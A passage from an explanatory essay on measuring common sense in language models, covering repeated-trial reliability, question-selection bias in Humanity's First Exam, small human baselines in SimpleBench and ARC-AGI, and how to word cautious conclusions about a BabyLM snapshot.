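To pass a family, a model must answer four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 right answers. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the models would pass only 61% of families, since $0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$. They did much better, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. Roughly one answer in five was wrong in the families they failed, so the models have real weak spots there but seem very reliable on the rest.

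The gap between the second and third measures was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst. Kelly and colleagues interpret such gaps as a failure to use a capability consistently. That is reasonable when an answer is hard to guess, like a list of five colors in the right order. It would be a mistake with yes-or-no questions, because a model that only guessed would have a gap of 88 points without any hidden capability. It would get a question right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, and all four times only 6% of the time.

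Repeating a question can only expose mistakes that a system makes some of the time. In October 2026 the AI company Elorian published *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)*, which presents a test of what people understand from pictures without effort. One question shows horses pulling plows and asks whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, so the correct answer is yes. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains hang slack. Each model's three identical wrong answers show that its error is stable, but counting them as three independent failures would overstate the evidence.

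With most early systems, a tester compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". These are the same every time she asks a question, so she learns nothing by repeating it. She can vary the wording instead, or the model's makers can retrain it from a different random start and see whether the second copy gets the same pairs right.

### What the exam leaves out

*Humanity's First Exam* tests little physical common sense. Only four of its 136 families are about everyday physics, such as gravity and hidden objects, and two are about causes and hypothetical events. A model that passed five of those six families could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Most of the exam tests visual perception, and mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according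 to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects what the scores mean. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A reviewer also had to find the question simple, easy for ordinary people to relate to, and shocking for a leading model to fail. The exam therefore consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and models would presumably make fewer mistakes on easy questions in general.

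Some of the seeds probably got in by luck. If all five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one wrong answer across 20 attempts. The models might then do quite well on that question in the finished exam. Marcus and Davis had a similar problem with the stories they selected using AI Dungeon. A tester who selects questions because one snapshot fails them should measure that snapshot's ability with other questions.

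The exam's method for calculating margins of error is worth copying, however. Rojas explains that the researchers resampled whole families of four related prompts. A program draws 136 families at random from the original 136, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and works out the score. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores give the interval. Because related prompts stay together, they aren't counted as four independent pieces of evidence. A tester could use the same procedure to resample her four situations instead of her 20 reworded pairs, which would show her how little evidence four situations provide.

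### Nine people and 213 questions

The lower reference point for a score is the result expected from guessing. The upper one usually comes from human performance and is often much less certain than the models' scores. SimpleBench, a test by Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained and a colleague, has 213 multiple-choice questions on space and time, social situations and tricks of wording. Each has six options, so guessing gives 16.7%. One question in SimpleBench's *Simple Bench Public* describes Beth putting ice cubes in a frying pan minute by minute and mentions an average. A reader who focuses on the arithmetic can forget that ice melts in a hot pan.

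According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. This average doesn't measure reliability, because a model that scores 80% might get the same four-fifths of the questions right every time or get every question right four times out of five. The standard prompt also tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint in a test full of trick questions.

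An early version of the *Simple Bench* website stated that English-speaking people can score over 90%, but the nine people its makers tested averaged 83.7%. The best of the 13 models tested at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 10.7%, less than random guessing would be expected to score, which suggests that the wrong options misled it.

Leading models have since caught up with that average. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) listed top scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro on September 8, 2026. The website's claim that people outperform every tested model is now crossed out, as are the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle.

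Whether models have overtaken people is harder to tell, because nine people are too few to settle a difference of 2.9 points. The uncertainty depends on how much people differ from each other. Suppose their scores typically differ from the average by 10 points. The 95% margin of error on an average of $n$ people is then about

$$t \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is 2.3 for nine people and close to 2 for large groups. Nine people give a margin of 7.7 points, so the true average could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. It would take about 50 people to bring the margin down to 2.9 points. The makers themselves wrote that, as a small, self-funded team, they couldn't recruit enough volunteers for robust averages.

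A bigger difficulty is that, as Tabbit reports, each person answered only 25 questions. That makes 225 answers for 213 questions, or about one per question, which is too few to show which questions most people get wrong and therefore whether a model's errors are ones that people share. People's success can vary a lot from one item to the next, and an average hides this. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of people playing small puzzle games without instructions, all ten players solved one game, 6 of 12 solved another and only 2 of 14 solved a third.

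Even with enough people, a tester has to decide which of them to compare a model with. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, means that at least two people solved at least part of each puzzle, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it. Its writer knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the puzzles used to rank models. AutumnBench, a test of learning how small simulated worlds work, compares models with the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts at each problem, according to PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding*. A model could beat the average person and still score below either baseline.

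Overestimating how well people perform can produce a false finding about models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) reexamines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding simple statements. It argues that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models, and that people and models alike had particular trouble where a sensible reader might infer more than the statement contained. The stew on the table, which nearly everyone expects to get warmer, seems to be such a case.

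For an early system, human answers are more useful for checking the questions than for setting a target, because a BabyLM clearly falls short of adults. If 20 adults answer both halves of each pair and a third of them get the same half wrong, the tester should rewrite that pair before giving it to any model.

### Wording the verdict

Even after careful testing, a tester can overstate the result by writing that the model "understands ropes" or "has no common sense". Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies publish coding scores with very little information about the prompts, tools or sampling used, so readers end up comparing numbers from different tests. The same problem arises with small models when one team compares probabilities and another reads written answers, especially since harder formats can hide more of a weak model's knowledge.

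Suppose the BabyLM got 11 of the original 20 pairs right, but only 5 of the 20 about frozen and wet ropes. A usable verdict might read as follows.

On December 5, 2026, we tested the snapshot saved after 60 million of the model's 100 million training words. We asked in English whether someone standing still could push a sledge, cart or boat with a named object, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model got both halves right in 11 of 20 new minimal pairs, where guessing would average 5. When both halves named the same object and only its stiffness changed, it got 5 of 20. The model distinguishes some stiff tools from limp ones by name, but we found no sign that it uses stated facts about stiffness. We will test it again when training ends.

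This specifies an ability narrow enough for someone else to test, along with the conditions, format and stage of training. It also reports the two scores separately. An average of 16 out of 40 would have hidden the difference between them.

"We found no sign" is deliberately weaker than "it cannot". Five right out of 20 is strong evidence that a system doesn't handle 60% of pairs, but hardly any evidence that it doesn't handle 30%, because a guesser is only 1.1 times as likely as a 30% system to get that score. The tester would need about 600 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart. If she can't write that many, she can state the smallest ability her test could have detected.

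The date of a test matters even if nobody changes the model, because a question can become public and its answer can spread. A conclusion about a snapshot goes out of date sooner. The tester should repeat the test when the model has learned from much more text, when its makers train it to follow instructions, or when someone finds her questions in its training data. In the last case she needs new pairs. Otherwise the old pairs are better for comparing snapshots, because they are equally difficult each time.

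She should fix the schedule in advance, since each extra test gives a guesser another chance to score well by luck. A guesser would reach 11 of 20 at least once in ten independent tests about 4% of the time. Small improvements between snapshots can also be luck. Suppose the finished model gets 14 of the original pairs right instead of 11, having gained four and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least four of the five changes would be gains about 19% of the time.
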